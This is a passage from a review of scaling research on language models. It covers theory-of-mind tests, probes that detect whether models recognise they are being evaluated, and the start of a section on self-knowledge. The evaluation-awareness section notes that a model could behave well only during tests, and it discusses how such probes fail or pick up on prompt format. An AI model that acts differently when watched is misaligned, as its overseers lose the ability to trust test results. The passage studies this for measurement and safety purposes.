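If this regression had a separate intercept for each model family, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 would contribute nothing to the estimated effect of size, because the main sample includes only one size of each. The estimate would depend on Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5.

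### When the character's belief is true

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, included a baseline for each family and version. They gave the same passages, with slightly different endings, to 17 open models from six families, most of them in both base and instruct variants. They analysed false-belief stories, in which the character doesn't see the move, separately from true-belief stories, in which the character does.

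Larger models did better on the false-belief stories and worse on the true-belief ones, as in the team's results for OLMo 2 at the end of its main pretraining run. Each of the first four rows covers 48 passages, and the last three are averages of those rows.

| Stories, % correct | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, "goes to get the book from the" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief, "thinks the book is in the" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
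| True belief, "goes to get the book from the" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief, "thinks the book is in the" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| All false-belief stories | 27 | 30 | 74 | 91 |
| All true-belief stories | 76 | 84 | 54 | 55 |
| All stories | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

Accuracy on the false-belief stories rises from 27% to 91% as the models grow, with a jump between 7B and 13B. A researcher who used only these stories might report that theory of mind emerges at around 10 billion parameters. If tested only on the true-belief stories, the same models would seem to get worse as they grow.

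A model's accuracy on each half of the test depends both on how much it uses what the character knows and on which place it prefers regardless. Comparing how often it chooses the original place in the two halves separates these effects. The 32B model chose the original place in 91% of the false-belief stories, where that is the right answer, and in 45% of the true-belief stories, where it is wrong. The difference of 46 points measures how much the character's knowledge changed the model's answers. A model that ignored this knowledge would score 0, and a perfect one would score 100. The 1B, 7B and 13B models scored 3, 15 and 28. By the same measure, the people in Trott and colleagues' comparison group would score about 65.

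The larger OLMo 2 models therefore follow the character's knowledge more closely. They also choose the original place more often overall, which lowers their accuracy on the true-belief stories. Accuracy over a balanced set of stories equals 50% plus half the difference between how often a model chooses the original place in false-belief stories and in true-belief stories, so a fixed preference for one place can't raise it above 50%. This makes the overall score that Trott and colleagues used a reasonable measure of sensitivity to knowledge. Within OLMo 2, that score rises by about 14 points per tenfold increase in size, more than their pooled estimate.

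Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that a model can fairly be credited with theory of mind only if it does equally well on true and false beliefs. None of the four OLMo 2 models meets that standard.

The study's regression measures size in billions of parameters rather than tenfold steps, so it treats an increase from 60B to 70B the same as one from 1B to 11B. As a result, about half of the variation in size within families comes from one pair, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The main estimate is that each additional billion parameters adds 0.05 to the log odds of a correct answer. The regression includes many interactions, so under the default settings of the team's software, this estimate probably applies only to base models on false-belief stories with "thinks" and is not an average over the whole test.

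Small differences in procedure also matter. Trott and colleagues list base OLMo 2 13B among their best models, at about 74%, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues' figures for it average 64%. That 10-point gap is larger than the pooled effect of making a model ten times bigger. Kouwenhoven and colleagues used an earlier checkpoint, a different verb in half of the passages and a different way of calculating the probability of a whole word.

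### The effect of the word "thinks"

Much of the pattern depends on whether the prompt uses "thinks" or "goes to get". In the false-belief story, John doesn't see Mary move the book out of the box. When the story ends with "John thinks the book is in the", OLMo 2's larger models nearly always choose the box, which is correct. But they also usually choose the box when John watched Mary move the book, which is wrong. With "John goes to get the book from the", they do worse on false beliefs and much better on true ones. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found the same effect of the verb across their whole sample of models.

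Their explanation is based on how people ordinarily use "knows" and "thinks". Someone who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" suggests that Bo may not have gone. In the text that models learn from, "thinks" probably often marks a mistaken belief, so a model may learn to expect a false belief whenever the word appears. That expectation helps the model with false-belief stories but misleads it when the character's belief is true.

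Trott and colleagues found that "thinks" also pushed their human participants towards the original place, about as strongly as it pushed the middle model in their sample. The character's knowledge, by contrast, affected people much more than it affected any model. Trott and colleagues also found that the verb had a stronger effect in larger models, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues, with their family baselines, found its effect about equally strong at every size.

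The pattern appears during pretraining, before any instruction training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 50 checkpoints of each OLMo 2 size and counted a model as right only if it answered correctly with both verbs. Accuracy on true and false beliefs diverged as training went on, and small models ended up better on true beliefs while large ones ended up better on false beliefs. They searched OLMo 2's public training data for the test passages and found none, so memorised answers are an unlikely cause.

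Across the whole sample, instruction training partly corrected the weakness on false-belief stories that omit the word "thinks", but reasoning training made it worse. The second result is weak evidence about models that reason in ordinary use, because the test compares next-word probabilities without letting them reason first.

The team tested whether the verb causes the answers by changing activations inside OLMo 2 7B Instruct. They took pairs of passages that differ only in their endings, recorded the model's activations at the last token, and subtracted the activations for the action verb from those for "thinks". They call the difference a think vector. They then added or subtracted this vector while the model processed a passage from a scenario they had not used to calculate it.

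In stories without "thinks", adding the vector raised accuracy on false-belief stories and lowered it on true-belief stories, while subtracting it had the opposite effects. Subtracting it also raised accuracy on true-belief stories with "thinks". Adding it to false-belief stories with "thinks" did not fit this pattern as neatly. It lowered accuracy, perhaps because the model was already near its maximum.

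The experiment is good evidence that information tied to the ending can change the model's answer without any change to what the character saw. It doesn't completely isolate the verb, because "thinks the book is in the" and "goes to get the book from the" differ in more than the verb. It also involved steering only one model, so it can't show whether the vector's effect grows with model size.

### Logic puzzles and a broader set of tasks

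An older study, *MindGames* (Sileo and Lernould, 2023), shows how much the prompt can affect how performance changes with model size. It used generated puzzles about who can know what. In a typical puzzle, Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. They hear that at least one of them is muddy. At first neither can tell whether their own forehead is muddy, but once both have said so, each can work out that it is. Bob, for example, can reason that if his forehead were clean, Alice would have known at once that hers was muddy. A logic program supplied the correct answers, so they didn't depend on the researchers' judgement.

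Sileo and Lernould tested Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Larger models did better when the prompt included five worked examples, but size made no difference when it included none. Four GPT-3 models showed no clear trend, although Sileo and Lernould were assuming their sizes, which ranged from 350 million to 174 billion parameters. The worked examples may have helped the larger Pythia models to reason, or only to handle true-or-false questions, which the much larger PaLM had already failed to do.

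The study also included a small classifier, with about 44 million parameters, that reached 83% accuracy after training on 11,200 of the puzzles. The researchers suspected that it relied on shortcuts in the wording and used its confident answers to mark puzzles that might contain them. Even so, a high score on this test clearly does not require a large model.

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tests a wide range of theory-of-mind abilities. It has 8,513 items in Chinese and English across 46 kinds of task, including ones about hidden emotions, white lies and what someone can see from where they stand. The study tested 22 models and presented each four-option question five times with the options in different orders. Larger models scored higher than smaller ones from the same family and release period. Llama 2 13B outscored Llama 2 7B, and Qwen 2.5 72B outscored Qwen 2.5 7B. But Qwen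 2.5 7B also outscored the older Llama 2 13B, which has almost twice as many parameters.

That last comparison counts against parameters as the explanation, but not against compute. By the 6ND formula:

Qwen 2.5 7B: 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.6 × 10²³ operations

Llama 2 13B: 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ operations

Training the smaller model took almost five times as much compute. Alibaba also trained it on newer data and probably on more multiple-choice questions, so the result doesn't show that compute caused the difference.

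Performance improved overall, but not on every task. On questions about what another person perceives, median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing, although human annotators agreed on the answers. GPT-5.1 scored 96% on hidden emotions but only 62% on a task about whether seeing something leads to knowing it, even though children master the second task earlier. An average over many social tasks can therefore rise while performance on some basic ones remains weak.

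### More parameters or more text?

OLMo 2's checkpoints offer some evidence about the amount of training text as a separate factor. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tracked the 7B model's progress on the belief stories and on a grammar test. The model passed 80% on grammar within 25 billion tokens, but needed at least 300 billion to stay above chance on the belief stories. Every Pythia model finished training at about 300 billion tokens. Pythia's weak scores may therefore partly reflect too little text, which is another reason to doubt that the number of tokens has no effect.

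The 7B model's accuracy on false-belief stories was erratic as it trained on more text, and got worse later in training. The 13B model ended up far ahead on those stories with 2.3 times the compute, but there was only one run of each size, and scores varied considerably between checkpoints. The difference could come from the extra parameters, the extra text or chance.

These studies support a link between size and accuracy within some model families. They don't show how much of that link comes from compute in general, because none of them compares models trained with equal compute but divided differently between parameters and text.

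### Harder tests within a family

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether models can track what a character believes about a cup's colour. For example, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna paint it but not Ben. The model has to complete "Carol thinks the cup is". They varied who painted last, so a model could not succeed by repeating the last colour. They report that models from three families failed at 3B parameters and models from three families succeeded at 7B, and they describe the ability as emerging sharply between those sizes.

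Only Qwen 2.5 provides a comparison within one family, and the change there looks less sharp. The 3B model scored 87%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two colours. The researchers counted this as a failure because its accuracy was 28 points higher when the painter whom Carol saw had acted last, which implies close to 100% in that order and a little over 70% in the other. The 7B model did well in both orders. Size seems to have made the model more dependable, but the 3B model was already doing better than chance.

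*EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on three tests for two model families, with two sizes of model in each. The scores used here come from runs without any of the special prompting methods that the study was designed to compare.

| Test | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi (short stories) | 72.2 | 71.7 | 74.1 | 71.5 |
| HiToM (longer stories, up to four nested beliefs) | 37.8 | 45.6 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
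| FANToM (long conversations) | 40.0 | 53.2 | 48.5 | 55.3 |

Larger models showed no clear advantage on the short stories, where scores varied by about 4 points between samples of questions, but they scored higher on the other two tests. Size may help more than the table shows. Xu and colleagues ran the 72B model in a compressed form, which can reduce accuracy. Google used distillation to train Gemma 2 9B but not the 27B model, and this may have raised the smaller model's scores.

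Long stories and conversations also require models to remember more details, so these gains might not be specific to beliefs. Two studies of Qwen3 support this possibility, since the larger model was mainly better at keeping track of what happened. *OmniToM* (2026) asked models to list the facts and the characters' beliefs in a story. On a combined measure of completeness and accuracy, the 32B model beat the 8B by about 8 points on facts, but by only about 2 on beliefs. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), Qwen3 32B answered 97% of HiToM's factual questions correctly, 12 points more than either the ordinary or the reasoning variant of the 8B model. On questions about a single character's belief, it scored 4 to 5 points lower than both 8B variants.

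The type of post-training made a bigger difference on the hardest HiToM questions, which involve beliefs nested four deep. The ordinary 8B variant got 37% of these right, and the reasoning variant got 21%.

Those nested questions are also easier than they look. Suppose a test asks where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. If all four watched together as someone put it in the fridge, the answer is the fridge. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how many separate events a reader needs to settle each layer of such a question. Only 2.5% of HiToM's fourth-order questions needed four events, and in 85% the answer matched either that of a question with fewer layers or the object's real location. A larger model could therefore improve on these questions without reasoning through four layers of belief.

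You et al. wrote new stories in which every layer depends on a different event. Four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, averaged 73.5% on first-order questions and 20.0% on fourth-order ones when they answered directly. GPT-6 Sol did best, but its score fell from 92.0% to 32.5%. The developers don't disclose the sizes of the closed models, so the study can't measure an effect of scale. It shows that the strong fourth-order scores in earlier work, including Street et al., need checking for the same shortcut.

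*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), from Google, reports similar results from a coordination game that tests whether models act on what someone else knows. Two copies of a model each choose one of four words without communicating, and they win if they choose the same one. One copy might play a tailor and the other a surgeon, with the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If only the tailor knows who the other player is, both should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric.

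Most of the 14 models chose the expected word together in only 20% to 30% of games of this kind, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so almost every time. The study included Gemma 3 at 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, but an effect of size would be hard to see among such low scores. In a separate analysis of the models' written reasoning, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 4 31B consistently kept track of who knew what. Gemma 4 31B is only slightly larger than Gemma 3 27B, so its newer training recipe probably matters more than its extra parameters.

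### What do failures on altered stories show?

The best-known objection to claims of theory of mind in language models comes from the psychologist Tomer Ullman. In 2023 he slightly changed standard false-belief stories, such as the one about the popcorn bag labelled "chocolate", so that the character should no longer be mistaken. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-3.5 passed many of the original stories but did not account for the changed belief in the altered ones.

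Kosinski's true-belief controls test for this problem, which weakens the evidence from the original stories. The OLMo 2 results suggest that size alone may not solve it, since the 13B and 32B models did worse than the 1B model on true-belief stories with the word "thinks".

But failing an altered story doesn't prove that a model can't follow beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that learned expectations about familiar stories and the word "thinks" may interfere with this ability rather than replace it. For example, OLMo 2 32B gets most true-belief stories with "thinks" wrong, but it chooses the original place less often in them than in the matching false-belief stories (65% against 98%). This suggests that what the character saw affects the model's answers, though often not enough to overcome its preference for the original place.

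People also fail tests of abilities they certainly have. In a small trial by You and colleagues, human participants answered 6.7% of the new fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7% of easier control questions. They could not reread the stories, so forgetting probably explains part of the low score.

In the same study, GPT-6 Sol could often record the characters' perspectives correctly but had trouble combining them into nested beliefs. Each model wrote down who saw which event, and an ordinary program then worked out the nested beliefs. On the written stories, GPT-6 Sol's fourth-order accuracy was 76% with this method and 42% when it reasoned step by step on its own.

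Correct answers are hard to interpret too. Sileo and Lernould note that a logic program would solve all of their puzzles, but few people would say it has theory of mind. Looking inside the model can help. In 7B models, Steele and colleagues found one set of activations that holds a value, such as the colour blue, and another that selects whether the answer should report a character's belief or reality. By changing the second set, they could switch a model's answer from the character's belief to reality. When they changed the text so that the character had seen a different painter, the model's answer about her belief changed in 99% of cases.

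This is better evidence than a test score that some models represent a character's belief separately from the facts. However, the stories used were very short, followed a few templates, and stated outright who saw what. Steele and colleagues studied the mechanism only in models of 7B and above because smaller ones did not perform the task reliably enough, so we don't know whether a weaker form of it exists at 3B. They also take no position on whether these internal states count as the model's own beliefs.

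## Does the ability to recognise a test grow steadily with size?

The evidence so far does not show that the ability to recognise a test rises steadily with size. Signs of evaluation awareness get stronger with size in some model families, stay flat in others and occasionally get weaker. Many of these signs seem to reflect the surface features of test prompts. The question matters for safety because a model that can tell a test from real use could behave well only during the test.

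*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation awareness follows a power law in model size, which would let developers forecast it in larger models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used nearly the same method, tested more sizes of some model families, and found no such law.

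### A probe made from 203 questions

Asking a model whether it is being tested may itself suggest a test. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used a probe to look for test recognition inside Llama 3.3 70B. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal activations. Both later studies adopted this method.

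The method starts with 203 multiple-choice questions, such as whether the model is aware that it is being evaluated, with "Yes" and "No" as the options. Each question appears twice, once with each answer. Manek calls the two versions an evaluation prompt and a deployment prompt, but in the published examples only the answer differs. In each layer of the network, the researchers record the activations at the answer and subtract the average for one set of answers from the average for the other. The resulting direction is the probe for that layer.

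They then test the probe on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset, half labelled as evaluation and half as deployment. Each prompt's score is how far its activations lie along the probe direction, averaged over its tokens. AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, as the chance that a random prompt from one group scores higher than a random prompt from the other. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The researchers report the result from the best layer, which was 0.816 for Llama 3.3 70B.

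### The two sets of results

Chaudhary and colleagues say they tested 15 instruction-trained models from four families, with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. They name only ten models in those families: five sizes of Gemma 3, two of Llama 3.1, two of Microsoft's Phi-3, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B. The total of 15 probably includes the Qwen 2.5 models, which they tested but left out of the main analysis as anomalous. Among the remaining models, the probe's signal tended to get stronger with size.

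Manek tested 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. The table also shows where in the network the probe worked best (0 is the first layer and 1 the last) and how often the model was right when asked directly whether each prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Stated answers, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 56.0 |
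| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 59.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 51.5 |

In Qwen 2.5, AUROC rises with size up to 3B, drops at 7B and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it falls with each increase in size. The best layer is near the end of the network in most of the small models and near the start in the two largest Qwen models. Manek suggests that larger models may represent the difference between tests and real use earlier in processing.

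Probe results and stated answers often don't match. Llama 3.2 1B has the strongest probe result but answers at chance, and only 60% of its answers were usable. The 1.5B and 3B Qwen models have the best probe AUROC in their family but the worst stated answers.

### Which differences are larger than the noise?

With n prompts in each group, a standard approximation for the standard error of an AUROC of A is:

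SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] ÷ n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUROC of 0.73 and 200 prompts per group, the standard error is about 0.025, or a 95% margin of about ±0.05. The margin for a difference between two models is about ±0.07 if their errors are independent. It is probably somewhat smaller here, because every model was scored on the same prompts.

By this standard, the gaps between Qwen 2.5 14B and 32B (0.024) and between 0.5B and 32B (0.019) could easily be noise. The drop from 3B to 7B (0.102) is about three standard errors, so it is probably real, although it is the largest of 15 possible comparisons within the family. Gemma 2's drop from 2B to 27B (0.170) is more than four standard errors.

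Reporting the best layer inflates every score. If a probe carried no information and the layers were independent, the best of 30 layers would still reach an AUROC of about 0.56 on average. Neighbouring layers are usually similar, which reduces the inflation, but larger models tend to have more layers and so more chances of a high score by luck. Scores can also change abruptly from one layer to the next. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026), a follow-up by the lead researcher of the 2025 study, reports 0.79 at layer 16 of Gemma 3 12B and 0.46 at layer 17. A fairer test would choose the layer using some of the prompts and measure AUROC on the rest.

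The two studies also choose the best layer differently. Manek takes the layer with the highest AUROC, while Chaudhary and colleagues take the one furthest from 0.5 in either direction, so 0.22 counts for as much as 0.78. There is a case for the second rule, since Manek notes that the sign of the score has no fixed meaning when the probe comes from answers but is applied to whole prompts. In Singh and Chaudhary's figures for Phi-3 Medium, the highest AUROC is 0.73 and the lowest is 0.22, so the two rules would select different layers and give the model different scores.

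### What does the probe detect?

Even a real difference in AUROC may have little to do with recognising tests. Nguyen and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.584 when they separated the same kind of prompts by length alone, and 0.598 when they counted special characters. Gemma 2 27B's best score, 0.586, falls between the two.

The very early peaks in the large Qwen models are also suspicious. Qwen 2.5 14B has 48 layers, so a depth of 0.021 is the first layer. Manek's probes use the activations entering each layer, and at the first layer these represent single tokens because the network has not yet combined information between them. The activation at the answer would depend only on whether the answer is the letter A or B. A probe built from it could not contain information about testing, yet it reached 0.754. If the layer numbering is as described, the score probably reflects which words and symbols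 the two groups of prompts contain, and the shift to early layers is weak evidence that large models recognise tests sooner.

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested the effect of format in Llama 3.1 8B. Probes trained, as is common, on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests labelled 98.8% of benchmark questions as tests. They also labelled 94.5% of ordinary requests as tests after an AI model rewrote them in a benchmark format, such as multiple choice. Rewriting the requests in a formal, academic style without the benchmark layout had almost no effect.

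When Devbunova trained the probe on both formats in both settings, its error rate on the reformatted requests fell to 7.2%, so the model seems to hold some information besides format. But that information may not be about testing. The conversational "tests" came from a different dataset than the ordinary requests, and the probe could have learned to tell the datasets apart.

A low AUROC doesn't show that a model lacks the information. Gemma 2 2B's stated answers were 77% correct. If its probe scores follow two bell curves of equal width, the probe's AUROC of 0.756 implies an accuracy of at most about 69%, so the model used information that the probe missed. A high AUROC shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model may never use it.

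### Later replications

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested about 35 open models with the same kind of probe and the same dataset of labelled prompts. The table shows each model's best-layer AUROC for families with at least two sizes.

| Family and variant | Sizes | Best AUROC, smallest to largest |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 instruct | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.680, 0.755, 0.810 |
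| Gemma 3 base | 1B, 4B, 12B | 0.761, 0.773, 0.696 |
| Gemma 2 instruct | 2B, 9B | 0.687, 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 base | 2B, 9B | 0.675, 0.755 |
| Llama 3.2 instruct | 1B, 3B | 0.860, 0.696 |
| Llama 3.2 base | 1B, 3B | 0.770, 0.757 |
| Qwen2 instruct | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 0.707, 0.659, 0.675 |
| Qwen2 base | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B | 0.753, 0.686, 0.752 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.718, 0.750, 0.748, 0.727, 0.684 |
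| Qwen3, reasoning on | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B, 14B | 0.734, 0.700, 0.729, 0.778, 0.696 |

The results partly support each study. Gemma 3's instruct models improve with size, and Singh and Chaudhary found the same pattern, with 0.61, 0.75 and 0.79 for the three sizes. The Llama 3.2 instruct results are close to Manek's. Neither Qwen generation shows a clear rise with size.

The results for Gemma 2 are less consistent. Manek's score falls by almost 0.10 between 2B and 9B, but Nayan and colleagues' scores rise slightly for the instruct models and by 0.08 for the base ones. Their table omits the 27B model, so it cannot test the larger part of Manek's decline, between 9B and 27B. The training method also changes between those sizes, because Google distilled the 2B and 9B models but not the 27B one.

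The two Qwen3 rows give an estimate of how much the procedure matters. They use the same trained models and differ only in whether the prompt's template turns reasoning on or off. This changes AUROC by about 0.05 for the 1.7B and 8B models, as much as many of the differences between sizes. Chaudhary and colleagues similarly found quite different peaks for GPT-OSS 20B with three templates.

Nayan and colleagues also repeated the probe test on Devbunova's dataset, which separates format from setting. The Gemma 3 instruct models had shown the clearest growth with size, but on this dataset their scores no longer rose steadily, at 0.745, 0.673 and 0.728. This suggests that the larger models' advantage on the original prompts came at least partly from format.

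Another of their results shows that the AUROC is a poor measure of how much information a model contains. In Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the probe built from questions about testing reached 0.707, while a classifier trained on the dataset's own prompts reached 0.996 on prompts it had not seen. The classifier could use any regularity that distinguishes the two groups of prompts, including topic and format, so its score does not show that the model has near-perfect awareness of being tested. But if almost all the relevant information is already present at 9B, comparing sizes with the first probe mostly measures how well one direction transfers from a set of yes-or-no questions to a set of prompts.

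### Clearer signals in larger Qwen3 models

A different kind of probe does find stronger signals in larger Qwen models. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) opened the same maths problem with a statement either that the answer would be scored for correctness or that a friend was asking casually. They trained a probe at each layer to identify which opening was used from the activations at the end of the prompt, using 80% of 400 examples, and tested it on the rest.

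| Model | Parameters used per token | Best-layer accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.6 billion | 71 |
| Qwen3 14B | 14 billion | 86 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | About 3 billion | 100 |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | About 22 billion | 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Not given | 71 |

The signal also became more localised. In the 0.6B model, accuracy was low and had no clear peak at any layer, while in the 14B model it peaked at layer 6. Five other properties the team studied, including the model's capability as described in the prompt, showed a similar overall trend. Average accuracy across all six properties rose from 63% at 0.6B to 85% at 14B and almost 100% in the two larger models.

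The prompt told these models that they were being tested. A program that searched for the word "scored" could have told the two versions apart. The experiment therefore measures how clearly a model carries an explicit statement through to the end of the prompt, which is easier than inferring a test from indirect clues. This may explain why the results differ so much from Nayan and colleagues' flat Qwen3 scores.

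Probe accuracy also tracks total parameter count better than training compute. Qwen3 30B-A3B uses few of its parameters for each token, so it took only about a fifth as much compute to train as the 14B model, but its probe was more accurate.

With 80 test examples, the 95% margins of error are about 10 percentage points for the 0.6B model and 8 for the 14B, not accounting for the choice of the best layer. The Llama 4 Scout result may be much less precise. Its accuracies for the six properties are 71, 71, 100, 86, 43 and 71%, all multiples of one-seventh, so the test may have included only seven examples. The result is therefore poor evidence about whether the trend extends beyond Qwen.

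Li and colleagues tested whether the probe direction affects behaviour by adding it to the activations while a model was answering. In the 14B and 30B models, strengthening this supposed signal of being tested made the answers less formal, the opposite of what the team expected. The direction evidently influences the output, but strengthening it doesn't simply make a model behave as if it were being tested.

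### Asking models directly

Behavioural tests don't require choosing a layer. Nayan and colleagues asked 37 models whether each of 500 chat transcripts came from an evaluation or from real use. Models with up to 2 billion parameters performed near chance, and the best model, Qwen3 14B, reached an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. Pooled across seven families, AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Instruction training added 0.05 to 0.17 within a family. The largest gain, in Gemma 2 9B, was more than the pooled trend would predict from a hundredfold increase in parameters.

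The pooled slope has the weaknesses of any cross-family comparison. A model's score on this task was also almost unrelated to its best probe score (rank correlation of −0.11), so the two methods would rank models differently. When Nayan and colleagues switched to the dataset that controls for format, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, one of the smallest models, scored highest at 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B Instruct fell from 0.676 to 0.508.

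Larger models give different reasons for their answers than smaller ones do. Singh and Chaudhary asked six models to identify tests and had another model classify their explanations. Formatting and artificial-looking details accounted for 96% of the main reasons given by the 1B Gemma 3 model, 94% for the 4B and 66% for the 12B. The share based on the purpose of the prompt or on recognising a known benchmark rose from under 2% to about 33%. The two Phi-3 models showed a similar change. However, larger models may simply write more sophisticated explanations, and the reasons they state may not be the ones that produced their answers.

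Models rarely mention being tested unless someone asks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) collected 3,000 answers per model to prompts from an honesty benchmark and used GPT-5.4 to look for any sign that the model suspected a test. GPT-5.4 found such signs in about 5% of Qwen3's answers at both 8B and 32B. In OLMo 3, it found them in 3.2% of answers at 7B and 6.1% at 32B, but nearly all of these signs were weak or ambiguous.

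In OLMo 3's public checkpoints, the 32B model was well ahead of the 7B model only after the final reasoning stage. After the first stage of instruction training, the 7B model's rate was slightly higher, at 3.7% against 3.4%. The later gap may therefore reflect how the two sizes responded to post-training.

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning helps models recognise tests. Nayan and colleagues found no reliable benefit from switching on reasoning in Qwen3 models of up to 14B. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that evaluation awareness was 9 to 31 percentage points higher in the reasoning variants of three much larger models than in their instruct variants. Size could explain the disagreement, but so could the prompts or how the variants were trained. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.75 across 12 current leading models. These scores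 are higher than those Nayan and colleagues found, but the two studies used different transcripts, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of size.

### What leaving out Qwen did to the power law

Without Qwen, Chaudhary and colleagues had little evidence about how the signal changes within a family. Their study includes only one size of GPT-OSS, which gives no slope, and two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Phi-3, which can't distinguish a line from a power law. Manek describes the earlier study as typically having one or two sizes per family, which overlooks the five sizes of Gemma 3. But Gemma 3 is the only family in the main analysis that can test the shape of the curve, and Chaudhary and colleagues describe its 27B model as an outlier.

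A power law also can't continue for long on this scale, because the distance from 0.5 can never exceed 0.5. Singh and Chaudhary's Gemma 3 scores give distances of 0.11 at 1B and 0.29 at 12B. A power law through those two points would reach perfect separation at just under 50 billion parameters, but Llama 3.3 70B scored only 0.816. The 2025 paper shows a smoothed trend line but gives no exponent for checking the claimed law.

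Qwen 2.5 was the only other family with many sizes, and in the team's own results its signal did not grow with size. They excluded it partly because its pattern across layers was unusual and partly because Qwen models had reportedly seen benchmark data. An unusual pattern across layers is a poor reason to exclude a family when testing whether a trend is general. They also applied this reason inconsistently, keeping Gemma 3 27B even though it peaked at layer 3, much like Qwen 2.5 32B at layer 2.

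Manek checked the second reason. Given the first 60% of a prompt from the test set, Qwen models were no better than Gemma or Llama models at reproducing the rest. All 11 models also predicted the test prompts less accurately than similar prompts from the same benchmark, the reverse of what memorisation would produce. These checks can't rule out that Qwen's training data contained a lot of general discussion of AI testing, but they give no reason to treat Qwen as a special case.

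Leaving out Qwen therefore made a pattern that depends on the family look like a general law. Fitting a separate intercept for each family would not fix this, because the families differ in slope as well as in baseline. Later papers still cite the law, and Heidari and colleagues use it to argue that evaluation awareness is unlikely to recede. With Qwen included, the 2025 data would have supported the narrower claim that this probe's signal grows with size among Gemma 3's smaller instruct models but not in Qwen 2.5.

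## Do larger models know more about themselves?

The answer depends on the kind of self-knowledge: judging whether an answer the model gave is right, drawing conclusions about itself from facts in its training text, or reporting on its internal states. Evaluation awareness could count as a fourth kind. Larger models were better at judging their own answers in a well-controlled 2022 comparison, but results from 2026 show no common trend. Among older models, larger ones were also better at drawing conclusions about themselves from training text. The best-known experiments on reporting internal states do not isolate the effect of size.

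### Better scores without better self-knowledge

Suppose two models each report 95% confidence in every answer, but the smaller model is right 60% of the time and the larger one 95%. Neither model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet the larger model is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. It also has a lower, and so better, Brier score, which here is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). The larger model scores 0.05 and the smaller one 0.36.

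A weak model can also score well by giving all its answers a low probability of being correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) points out that the small models in the study got good Brier scores on programming problems because almost all of their solutions were wrong.

AUROC removes this problem when it measures how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The two models whose confidence is always 95% both score 0.5. But AUROC still tends to rise with accuracy, and signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception and memory, explains why. An ideal observer in this theory might choose between two options using noisy evidence, with confidence equal to the strength of that evidence. The quality of the evidence, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the average evidence for the two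 options.

| d′ | Answers right | AUROC of the observer's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.66 |
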